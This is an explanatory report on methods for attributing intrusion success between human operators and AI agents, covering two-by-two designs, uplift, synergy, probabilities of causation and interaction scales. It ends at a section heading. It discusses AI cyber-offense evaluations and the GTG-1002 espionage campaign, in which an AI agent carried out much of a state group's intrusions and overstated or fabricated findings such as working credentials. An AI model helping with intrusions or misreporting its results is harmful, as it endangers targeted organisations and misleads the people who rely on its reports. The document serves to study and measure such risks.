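# Attributing credit for intrusion success between human operators and AI agents

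## The four conditions and what they measure

When a person directs an AI agent and the two break into a computer system, both have usually contributed, but it is seldom obvious how much each did. Attributing credit means estimating how often the same break-in would have succeeded without the person, without the agent, or without either. Government institutes, AI companies and university groups study this on test systems. Some want to know how much more harm an attacker could do with an agent's help, and others want to know what an agent could do without human guidance. The statistical tools come from experimental design, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on how people and AI systems perform together in other kinds of work.

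A university hacking contest shows why counting solved challenges is not enough to assign credit between humans and agents. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a live 24-hour event with 17 newly written challenges and, in parallel, tested twelve pairings of agent software and AI model on the same challenges. The best pairing solved 12 challenges without human guidance, enough for second place on the human scoreboard. Its developers then returned to the five failures in a mode that let them watch the agent's progress and step in. This produced two more solutions, and the combined score took first place. On one of the two, the agent had earlier used up its budget trying to launch a program that needed a display its environment did not have. A person steered it away from that dead end, supplied a file that a firewall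 had blocked, and later prompted it to read more of the program, while the agent did the rest of the work.

Two of the fourteen solves came in the second round, but they may not be due to the developers' help, because that round also gave the agent extra attempts, which alone might have solved one of the five. The paper reports no attempt by the developers without the agent, so they might have managed both solves on their own. It also reports no repeat of the twelve successes with a person in the loop, where a bad hint could have turned a success into a failure. The student teams cannot serve as a baseline for unaided people, because the organisers had given 41 of the 95 competitors an AI assistant.

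### Terms

The operator is the person who directs, supervises or approves an agent's work during an intrusion attempt. An agent is an AI model that plans and runs commands itself through tools, unlike a chatbot that only advises. A target is one test system or challenge with a defined success criterion, and a run is one attempt on one target under one condition.

Most targets are either capture-the-flag (CTF) contests or cyber ranges. In a CTF, each challenge hides a string of text, the flag, and submitting it proves that the challenge was solved. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents attempt a multi-step intrusion. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes The Last Ones, a range used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully.

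A run counts as an intrusion success if it meets the target's criterion within time and money limits that the evaluators set beforehand. Each run either succeeds or fails, and the average over many runs is a probability. Published scores often differ slightly from this per-run rate. Tang and colleagues gave each agent up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt produced the flag. Their score of 12 out of 17 is therefore the success rate within three attempts, which will normally be higher than the rate per run.

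### The two-by-two table

The operator can be present or absent, and so can the agent, which makes four conditions. Take an invented set of results, simple enough to carry through every later calculation:

| | Agent absent | Agent present |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator absent** | Neither: 0.05 | Agent alone: 0.40 |
| **Operator present** | Human alone: 0.20 | Team: 0.60 |

In the "neither" cell, someone starts conventional automated tools and leaves them to run, since a break-in that nobody attempts cannot succeed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early comparison of this kind, in which vulnerability scanners exploited none of a set of publicly known flaws while an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them. Scanners were weak competition because they exist mainly to find flaws, not exploit them, but their score of zero shows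 that the agent's score did not come from easy targets that any tool would have exploited.

The four cells of the table can be compared only if the same conventional tooling is available in each, and evaluators do not always provide it. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), an evaluation of two versions of the penetration-testing system PentestGPT, forbids the agent to use any scanner that would run most of the assessment on its own. That rule is sensible for testing an agent's own abilities, but in a four-way comparison, adding the agent would also remove the scanner, and the difference between the cells would combine the effects of both changes.

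### What the same target would have yielded

Each cell implies a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. For example, saying that the operator added something means that the same target would have held out more often if the agent had attacked it alone. Statisticians call the result that a unit would show under a given condition its potential outcome. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) applies this idea to experiments with several two-level factors. It describes a hypothetical matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each combination of factor levels. With an operator and an agent as the factors, there are four columns. The row for one target might show that tooling alone and the human alone fail, while the agent alone and the team succeed. On that target, adding the operator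 to the agent made no difference to the outcome, however busy the operator was during the team's successful run.

Each unit goes through only one condition, so an evaluator observes only one entry in each row. Software targets partly solve this problem because the evaluator can reset a challenge and give it to a fresh copy of the agent. But a person who has solved the challenge cannot come to it fresh, and an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The evaluator therefore cannot determine from the data whether the operator caused a particular break-in, but can estimate each column's average if runs are assigned to conditions at random. Those averages are the four probabilities in the table. They do not show how often the operator saved a run that the agent would have lost, or lost one that the agent would have won.

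The framework assumes, first, that a unit's outcome depends only on its own condition and not on what happened to other units. Intrusion tests can violate this assumption. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reports that one AI model used the progress a different model had already made, which saved it time and money. A run that starts from a partly compromised system should not be counted with runs that start from an uncompromised one. The framework also assumes that no condition has hidden versions, which is harder to satisfy because "agent alone" can describe many different setups.

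### Reading the quantities off the table

A simple effect is the change in success from adding one party while the other stays either present or absent. With two parties, there are four simple effects. Synergy is instead a comparison between the team and whichever party does better alone.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's effect, agent absent | 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Operator's effect, agent present | 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.20 |
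| Agent's effect, operator absent | 0.40 − 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Agent's effect, operator present (uplift) | 0.60 − 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Synergy | 0.60 − 0.40 (the better party alone) | 0.20 |

Uplift is the agent's simple effect when the operator is present, calculated as team success minus human-alone success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that organizations have used the term differently: RAND for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK institute for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and OpenAI, which rarely uses it, for differences between model versions. The paper also objects that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive or negative. In this report, uplift can be negative.

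In the running example, synergy and the operator's effect with the agent present are both 0.20, because the agent is the stronger party and so "the better of the two" and "the agent alone" are the same cell. The two measures differ when the person is stronger. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which is the source of the definition of synergy and calls uplift "augmentation", describes an image-classification task in which people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Adding the person to the AI gained 17 points, but synergy was only 9 because it is measured against the person's 81%. On another task in the same set of experiments, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. Anyone who measured only the people and the pair would have seen an uplift of 14 points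 and called the collaboration a success, although synergy was minus 4.

Dasgupta and colleagues follow the convention of averaging a factor's two simple effects into a "main effect", which is 0.175 for the operator and 0.375 for the agent. These averages are convenient but describe no actual situation, because an attacker either has the agent or does not. The interaction is based on the difference between a party's two simple effects (0.20 and 0.15 for the operator), and its size and even its sign depend on the scale of measurement.

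### Full designs and partial ones

A factorial experiment fills all four cells, while an ablation starts from the full team and removes one party. In this example, removing the operator lowers success from 0.60 to 0.40, and removing the agent lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20. Each ablation covers two cells, and even running both doesn't show what tooling would achieve unattended, or what either party adds when the other is missing. The two falls sum to 0.60 only by coincidence, and they don't divide the team's success into one third for the operator and two thirds for the agent. Tooling alone would have achieved 0.05, so there is only 0.55 to divide, which is less than the sum of the two falls.

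Uplift trials leave a different gap, because they don't test the agent alone. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to AI models and the other half none. Such a trial fills the human-alone cell and a version of the team cell in which the AI is a chatbot and the person types the commands. With the running example's figures, the success rates would be 0.20 and 0.60, and the uplift would be 0.40. Those results would be correct, but they would be the same whether the agent alone succeeded in 10% of runs or in 80%. The person and the agent need each other in the first case, whereas in the second the person lowers the success rate and an attacker would do better to run the agent alone.

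*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had language models, and found the assisted group about four times as accurate. It also tested the models alone, which a two-arm trial would not have done, and they often beat the novices who were using them. The design carries over to intrusion, but the numbers do not, because the subject was biology and most of the tasks were written questions.

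Agent benchmarks have the opposite defect, since they test only the agent working alone. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed the whole intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts, dig.watch reports. That is a rough estimate for the agent-alone condition. A competent operator might have raised the rate to nine in ten or made no difference, and without a human-alone figure nobody can tell whether the model is better than an ordinary professional.

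Whether a benchmark fills a second cell depends on what it compares the agent with. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of 100 papers, sorts these comparisons by whether they set the agent against non-AI tools, earlier machine-learning methods, plain language models, humans, other agents or stripped-down versions of itself. A comparison with non-AI tools can fill the "neither" cell, and one with humans can fill the human-alone cell. A comparison with another agent, or with a stripped-down version of the same one, only adds a second agent-alone figure. Research on collaboration usually has a figure for humans alone but not for the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without generative AI on all kinds of tasks. Only 171 of these also measure the AI alone, so synergy is unknown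 for the other nine-tenths.

Results from another study can seldom fill in for a missing condition. RAND's uplift trial tested people alone and people with AI. Sperisen and colleagues added AI alone by giving the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an agent, which solved every one in under an hour. However, the trial's participants had used chatbots from 2025, and the agent ran on models from 2026, so the comparison mixes the effect of removing the person with the effects of switching from chatbot to agent and using newer models. *Big Enough to Break Out* acknowledges the same problem in comparing an older system that keeps a person in the loop with a newer, autonomous one that runs on a different model. It therefore describes how capability changed without making a claim about the cause.

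### What "alone" means

Even an AI agent working on its own depends on people to choose the target, write the instructions, supply the tools and pay for the run. In the RAND re-test, people also provided what the report calls "minimal human oversight to work around hung processes". Restarting a stalled run takes no hacking skill, but without a restart the run might have counted as a failure.

Published work differs on how much human involvement an automated system may have. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) notes that some supposedly automated systems still need people to interpret output, pick out key information and guide the choice of tools. It adopts a principle of "minimal human intervention" but leaves open how much is minimal. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), on emergency response, is more specific. In its AI-only condition,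 a human commander sets the initial goal ("Contain the spill") and then does nothing more. Having a person only accept or reject the AI's finished plan is a separate condition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise proposes a first round with no user involvement, with assistance added only afterwards.

As a working rule, an agent acts alone if people fix all of their input before the run starts, including the goal, target, instructions, tools, budget and stopping conditions. Any later human contribution, however small, makes it a team run. A run can still count as agent-alone if a script restarts it on a criterion set in advance, such as ten minutes without output. A person who looks at the screen and decides that the process has hung is an operator.

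*HERA* (2026), which tests an agent that takes measurements on quantum devices, shows how to record human interventions. It counts every message the operator sends after granting autonomy as an intervention, and lists them all. The only exception is a message the operator resends unchanged after an outage at the model's provider. On one device, the agent stopped at a safety check and resumed only after the operator ruled the reading acceptable. A looser count might have omitted that ruling as a formality, even though the agent needed it to continue.

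By this rule, any RAND run in which a person dealt with a hung process belongs in the team cell, with an unskilled operator. This doesn't weaken the report's main claim that people without expertise can now carry out these attacks, since that claim is about novices working with an agent. But the results don't cleanly measure what the agent would do unattended. To measure that, an evaluator would have to automate the restarts or score stalled runs as failures.

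The team cell needs the same care, since "with an operator" covers everything from approving a plan to typing half the commands. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a contest in which the 17 teams that kept a human in the loop solved 2.7 challenges on average, and the 3 teams that used a hybrid of human and autonomous work solved 7.7. The gap is weak evidence about which arrangement is better, because the hybrid group was so small and the teams may have differed in experience. But a two-by-two table would put both arrangements in the team cell, and their combined average would not accurately describe either one.

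One weakness of the rule is that it sorts human input by when it arrives rather than by how much it matters. An expert who writes a page of advice about a particular target before the run starts has contributed a great deal, but the rule would credit all of it to the agent. The remedy is to use the same instructions for every target and publish them. Sperisen and colleagues describe theirs as simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, which matters as much for interpreting their result as the hung processes do.

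## Doing most of the work and causing the success

People often credit an intrusion to whoever did most of the work. An investigator can estimate each party's share of the work from logs, but that share doesn't show whether the intrusion would have failed without the human operator or without the AI agent. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from a real espionage campaign.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

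In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 entities, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own and that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

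Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it inferred how the work was split from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. People chose the targets and decided whether the agent could move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether it could use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work.

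Later statements apply the same percentage to different things. Anthropic's summary post with the same title applied it to the campaign as a whole. A letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described it as a share of the "tactical workload". Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress it was both a share of the campaign's tasks and a share of work that had previously required humans, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

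These shares need not be equal. In the sequence above, the person accounts for about 3 percent of the working time using the two shortest times, and 4 percent using the two longest. The person also makes 100 percent of the decisions to go ahead with exploitation.

Several outside experts doubted the 90 percent figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, found it hard to accept because chaining the phases of an attack without human validation remains difficult. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, told the same outlet that much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, did not believe attackers could get a model to comply when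 other users could not.

Outsiders have had little to check the estimate against. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others look for the same activity. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists the campaign, but its entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

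Klein also conceded that the campaign was not fully automatic, and that the hardest part was building the framework that directed Claude, which people did. The human share of 10 to 20 percent seems to leave this work out, since Anthropic describes it as people's direct engagement in starting the campaign and authorising its steps. Including the framework would raise the human share, perhaps by a lot, without changing how the intrusions happened.

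Even if everyone agreed on exactly how much of the work Claude did, that would not settle whether it caused the intrusions to succeed. The GTG-1002 case fills only one cell of the two-by-two table, the one for humans and AI working together, with a handful of successes in about 30 attempts. Nobody outside the group knows how many of the targeted organisations it would have entered without Claude, and not even the group knows how many Claude would have entered with no one reviewing its work. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. If she is right, Claude's causal contribution was small, however much of the work it did.

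Anthropic comes closest to a counterfactual with an estimate, which Graham called preliminary, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. This measures labour saved. If the group had ten hackers to spare, it might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, later and at greater cost, so Claude would have added few successes. Nearly all the successes might have depended on Claude if the group had only one hacker. Graham's written testimony defines uplift as the benefit people get from a model compared with attempting the same outcome without one. But its example, the share of tasks that Claude automated, involves no such comparison.

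### Three cases in which effort misleads

Suppose an agent has to ask for approval before each important step and the operator never refuses. The operator spends only a few seconds on the intrusion. If an evaluator removes the operator but leaves the approval step in place, the agent waits forever and the success rate falls to zero. If the evaluator instead replaces the operator with a script that always approves, the success rate stays the same. The comparison with the script better measures what the operator contributed, because removing the operator shows only that the designers built the agent to wait.

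The approvals in GTG-1002 may have been different. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's illustration of the attack shows at least four steps where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back for more work. An operator who sends work back changes what the agent does next, which a script that always approves could not do. A log of refusals and corrections would show how much the reviews mattered, but as Easterly pointed out, the public does not know how often people had to intervene.

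The law can weigh the approving operator differently. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines when a civilian who joins a cyberattack during a war takes a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection from attack. The test does not depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway. Someone who finances weapons may be indispensable without participating directly, while a lookout at an ambush participates directly even if the ambush would have succeeded without one. Under the paper's analysis, a hacktivist who approves each step of an agent's attack fits the existing category of direct participation, because a human still makes the operative decisions. One who only configures and launches an autonomous system falls outside that category and by default counts as an indirect participant. An operator who always approves could therefore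 be a direct participant even if the approvals make no difference to the success rate.

A short hint can decide whether an intrusion succeeds. Suppose an agent has worked for eight hours and is stuck, the operator spends two minutes pointing out something it missed, and the agent then finishes the intrusion. The operator did 0.4 percent of the work by time. But if the agent would never have recovered without the hint, and the operator could not have done the rest without the agent, then the success depended entirely on each of them. Each contributed 100 percent, for a total of 200 percent. Shares of effort always add up to 100 percent because they divide a fixed total, but causal contributions need not, because each compares the run with a different alternative, one without the hint or one without the agent.

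The hint might also have been unnecessary, since the agent could have found a way forward on its own ten minutes later. An evaluator can test this by saving the state of the agent and the target just before the hint, then rerunning the agent from that point many times without it. Such reruns would have helped settle whether the developers' steering mattered in the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues ran.

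The last case is overdetermination, in which more than one cause would have been enough. If an operator and an agent split the work on a target evenly, and either would have succeeded alone, removing one of them does not change the outcome. By that test each contributed nothing, although the intrusion succeeded and each did half the work. This is probably common on easy targets, which both a skilled person and a capable agent can reliably compromise.

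### The probability that the operator was needed

An evaluator who knows only success rates can still say something about single cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. For the operator, it is the chance that a successful team run would have failed if the agent had worked alone:

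PN = P(the agent alone would have failed | the operator was present and the team succeeded)

The probability of necessity is harder to estimate than an average effect because it also depends on whether the team succeeds on the same runs that the agent would have won alone. Success rates alone are therefore not enough to estimate it. They are enough for the average effect, which needs only two rates, 0.60 for the team and 0.40 for the agent alone in the running example. They are also enough for averaged credit such as the Shapley value, which needs only the rates in the four cells.

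The two rates do set limits. If evaluators assign runs to conditions at random, and *p* is the success rate with the operator and *q* the rate without, Tian and Pearl's bounds are:

- lower bound: (*p* − *q*) / *p*, or zero if *q* is larger than *p*
- upper bound: the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*, divided by *p*

With *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.40, the lower bound is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, and the upper bound is 0.60/0.60, or 1. Two ways of filling in the outcomes of 100 runs show why the range is so wide.

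| What would happen in each run | Operator never spoils a run | Operator spoils as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without the operator | 40 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with the operator | 20 | 60 |
| Succeeds only without the operator | 0 | 40 |
| Fails either way | 40 | 0 |
| **Team successes that needed the operator** | **20 of 60 (0.33)** | **60 of 60 (1)** |

Both columns give 60 successes for the team and 40 for the agent alone, so a trial of any size could not distinguish between them. The operator helps modestly in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column the operator rescues every run the agent would have lost and ruins every run it would have won. The right-hand case is very unlikely, but milder mixtures of rescued and ruined runs are quite possible, and each gives a probability between the values for the two columns.

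The answer is a single number, 0.33, if the operator never turns a success into a failure. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. They point out that epidemiologists often report the lower bound as the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure without stating the assumption, though that interpretation requires it. The assumption is strong for intrusions, because an operator can give a bad hint or reject a step that would have worked.

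The same calculation gives a narrower range for the agent. The team succeeds in 0.60 of runs and the human alone in 0.20, so the probability that the agent was necessary for a given team success is between 0.67 and 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted causation when an exposure more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above one half if nothing else confounds the comparison. The agent meets this threshold because it triples the success rate. The operator raises the rate by a factor of only 1.5 and does not meet it, but may still have been necessary for most of the successes.

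Evaluators can narrow the range by running the agent alone on the same target many times. If it never succeeds, any team success on that target needed the operator, and if it always succeeds, none did. On most targets the agent will succeed some of the time, which leaves some uncertainty. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a more general approach that uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some of the patterns that the success rates alone would allow. These methods don't help with GTG-1002, because without a success rate for either party alone, the probability that an intrusion needed the operator, or the agent, could be anything from 0 to 1.

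### Degree of responsibility

The probability of necessity treats each success as either needing the operator or not, so it gives neither party credit for an overdetermined success. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposes a measure for single cases that avoids this. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. The degree is zero if the party was not a cause.

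Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the case of the hint that rescued a day's work, the operator and the agent each get 1. When either could have succeeded alone, the success depends on one party only if the other is removed. Removing the other is one change, so each gets 1/2, which is more sensible than zero.

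Some evidence suggests that people assign responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model. These results support the model as a description of human judgement, but they do not show that evaluators should use it to measure an agent's capability.

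The main objection is that the number depends on how the analyst models the event. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, her degree rises to 1. It falls back to 1/2 if the analyst rules out the case where Billy throws and misses, because he is a perfect shot. Similarly, if an agent breaks in and the operator would have done so ten minutes later, the agent could score either 1/2 or 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the underlying definition of cause to account for what is normal. This gives a reason to discount strange hypotheticals, but someone still has to decide what is normal for an operator and an agent.

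The measure also requires the analyst to know how the outcome depends on each party, including whether either would have succeeded alone on that occasion. Investigators usually do not know this. Chockler and Halpern account for uncertainty with another measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. For GTG-1002, an outsider would have to guess how likely the group would have been to enter the same few organisations by hand, and the result would depend largely on that guess.

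## Interaction between operator and agent on different scales

An operator may add more or less to an agent's success rate than to that of conventional tooling. The interaction is this change in one party's effect when the other is present. Evaluators can compare success rates by their difference, ratio or odds ratio, and the choice can determine whether the two parties appear to help or hinder each other.

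### Differences, ratios and odds

The success rate is N with neither party (0.05 in the running example), H with the human alone (0.20), A with the agent alone (0.40) and T with the team (0.60).

On the difference scale, the interaction is the operator's effect with the agent minus the operator's effect without it, (T − A) − (H − N) = 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05. Zero means no interaction. Starting from the agent's effects gives the same answer, 0.40 − 0.35.

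On the ratio scale, a party's effect is the factor by which it multiplies the success rate. The operator multiplies the rate by 4 without the agent (0.05 to 0.20) but only by 1.5 with it (0.40 to 0.60). The interaction is 1.5/4, or about 0.38, where 1 would mean no interaction.

The odds scale works the same way but uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, instead of probabilities. A success rate of 0.60 has odds of 1.5. The operator multiplies the odds by 4.75 without the agent and by 2.25 with it, so the interaction is 0.47.

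The signs disagree because each scale sets a different standard for a team with no interaction.

| Scale | Formula | Interaction | Team success if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | T − H − A + N | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Ratio | (T × N) / (H × A) | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| Odds | the ratio formula, using odds | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The team's success rate of 0.60 is above the difference standard and below the other two. No team could meet the ratio standard, because a success rate can't exceed 1. Even a team that never failed would have a ratio interaction of only 0.63, which would look like interference.

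Such reversals also happen in real data, and without an impossible standard. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses a lung cancer study in which the risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos only, 0.0095 with smoking only and 0.0450 with both. The interaction is +0.030 when measured by differences in risk and 0.78 when measured by ratios. Asbestos added far more to the risk for smokers than for non-smokers, but it multiplied smokers' risk by less because their risk was already higher.

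A finding that operator and agent "interact" therefore means little unless the evaluator names the scale. The difference and ratio scales can both show no interaction only if (H − N) × (A − N) = 0, which requires at least one party to have no effect when working alone. If each has an effect alone, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. If the operator raises success without the agent but lowers it with the agent, this reversal appears on the difference, ratio and odds scales.

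### Two attempts side by side

A more concrete standard is the probability that the operator or the agent would get in if they attacked separate copies of the same target without communicating. If the attempts are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.52. The real team's 0.60 is 8 percentage points higher, which suggests that working together achieved something two separate attempts would not.

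Pharmacologists call this standard Bliss independence. The original example, according to *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, was an organism exposed to two poisons that attack different vital systems, so either can kill it without affecting how the other works. The formula is H + A − H × A, which again gives 0.52.

The figure of 0.52 assumes that each party runs the conventional tooling separately. If the tooling would produce the same result both times, its successes should count only once, and the standard falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.6)/0.95, or 0.49.

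Independence is a strong assumption, because the targets that defeat a person often defeat an agent too. Bliss allowed for this with a correlation term, *r*. In the version given in *Drug Combinations*, the expected success rate is A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − *r*), where A is the stronger party's success rate and H is the weaker party's. The expected rate is 0.52 when *r* is 0 and falls to 0.40 when *r* is 1, because the weaker party then succeeds only where the stronger one already does. *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* (Arun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to cancer drugs. The results of 12 of 18 drug combinations from clinical trials could be explained by the drugs' separate effects and a correlation between patients' responses, without assuming that the drugs helped each other.

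Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard. The human succeeds on 35% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, and the agent on 75% and 5%. Their averages are still 0.20 and 0.40. Two independent attempts would succeed on 84% of the easy targets and 10% of the hard ones, an average of 0.47, which is below the 0.52 that the formula gives for the overall averages. If the human's two rates are swapped, so that the human does better on the targets that are hard for the agent, the average rises to 0.57. An evaluator should therefore calculate the standard for each target and then average, which requires repeated runs on every target. An evaluator who applies the formula to the overall averages could credit teamwork for a result that came from complementary strengths, or miss real teamwork on targets that are hard for both.

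Operators and agents likely share some failures because they have similar knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI that draws on some of the same evidence. The more the evidence overlaps, the less the advice can add. In the model, people treat the advice as independent, so they count the shared evidence twice and can decide worse than they would have alone. For example, an operator might abandon a promising route because the agent also thinks it is closed, although both are relying on the same outdated documentation. The team would then fall below the side-by-side standard, since two parties working separately can't dissuade each other. The model is theoretical and does not deal with intrusions.

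Beating 0.52 also doesn't show that adding the operator was the best use of the extra effort. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes two drugs with identical effects, each producing a 25% response at a dose of 4. Bliss independence predicts a response of about 44% for the combination, so 50% would count as synergy. But a dose of 8 of either drug alone would produce 91%. In the running example, at least one of two independent runs of the agent alone would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is more than the team achieves. A second run would add less if the agent kept failing on the same targets.

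### Success rates near zero and one

Ratios become unstable when conventional tooling almost never succeeds. Suppose N falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the other three rates stay the same. The difference interaction falls from 0.05 to 0.01, while the ratio interaction falls from 0.38 to 0.08. The team's expected success rate on the ratio scale rises from 1.6 to 8. At N = 0, the separate ratios and odds ratios for the operator and agent are undefined because they require division by zero.

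Success rates of zero do occur in practice. In the early comparison between GPT-4 and vulnerability scanners, the scanners exploited nothing. Chance can also produce a zero, since tooling that succeeds 5% of the time will have no successes in 20 runs about 36% of the time. Some analysts add half a success and half a failure to every cell to avoid dividing by zero, but the result then depends mostly on the number of runs. If the observed rates are 0, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, the odds interaction is 0.19 with 20 runs per cell and 0.02 with 200.

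Differences have the opposite weakness, at the top of the range. Suppose the agent alone succeeds in 0.95 of runs, while N and H stay at 0.05 and 0.20. The operator adds 0.15 to the tooling but can add at most 0.05 to the agent, so the difference interaction cannot exceed −0.10, however skilled the operator is. If the team succeeds in 0.99 of runs, the operator has prevented four out of five of the agent's failures. The difference interaction is −0.11, but the odds interaction is 1.10, which is slightly positive.

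Many current agents are close to this limit on existing challenges. In the RAND re-test, Claude Code solved every challenge, so an operator could not have raised the success rate. If the human alone does better than the tooling on such a set, the difference interaction must be negative. Harder targets would leave more room for improvement, but the tooling would also be more likely to score zero on them. An evaluator may need targets of several difficulties to avoid both problems, and should report results for each difficulty separately.

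### The product term in a logistic regression

Analysts often estimate interactions with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × operator + *b*₂ × agent + *b*₃ × operator × agent

Here "operator" and "agent" are each 1 if the party is present and 0 if not. The last term is the product term, and its coefficient, *b*₃, is the logarithm of the odds interaction. In the running example, *b*₃ is log(0.47), or −0.75. It is negative even though the operator adds more to the success rate with the agent (0.20) than without it (0.15).

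Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction in probabilities generally does not equal the effect of the product term in these models and can have the opposite sign. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, report a review of 72 articles from 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in such models. None of the articles interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly.

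This happens because the logistic curve is S-shaped, so the same increase in log odds raises the probability a lot in the middle of the range and very little near 0 or 1. Without the agent, the operator raises the success rate from 0.05, where the curve is flat, but with the agent the starting point is 0.40, where the curve is steep. If *b*₃ were zero, the team's success rate would be 0.76 and the difference interaction would be +0.21. The actual coefficient of −0.75 lowers the team's success rate to 0.60, which still leaves an interaction of +0.05.

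To get the interaction in probabilities, the analyst uses the model to predict the four success rates and then calculates T − H − A + N. The analyst also has to calculate the uncertainty of this result, because a significance test on *b*₃ tests only the interaction in odds.

When the model includes a term for target difficulty, the difference interaction varies from target to target. If one set of targets is so easy that the tooling succeeds half the time, and the rest of the model is unchanged, the predicted rates for that set become 0.83 for the human, 0.93 for the agent and 0.97 for the team. The difference interaction is then −0.29, although *b*₃ has not changed. An average over both sets of targets could be close to zero and misrepresent both.

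The coefficient is still a valid measure of the odds interaction, and VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting it alongside an additive measure. They explain that it dominates published work because standard software prints it automatically, while additive measures take extra steps.

### The case for differences

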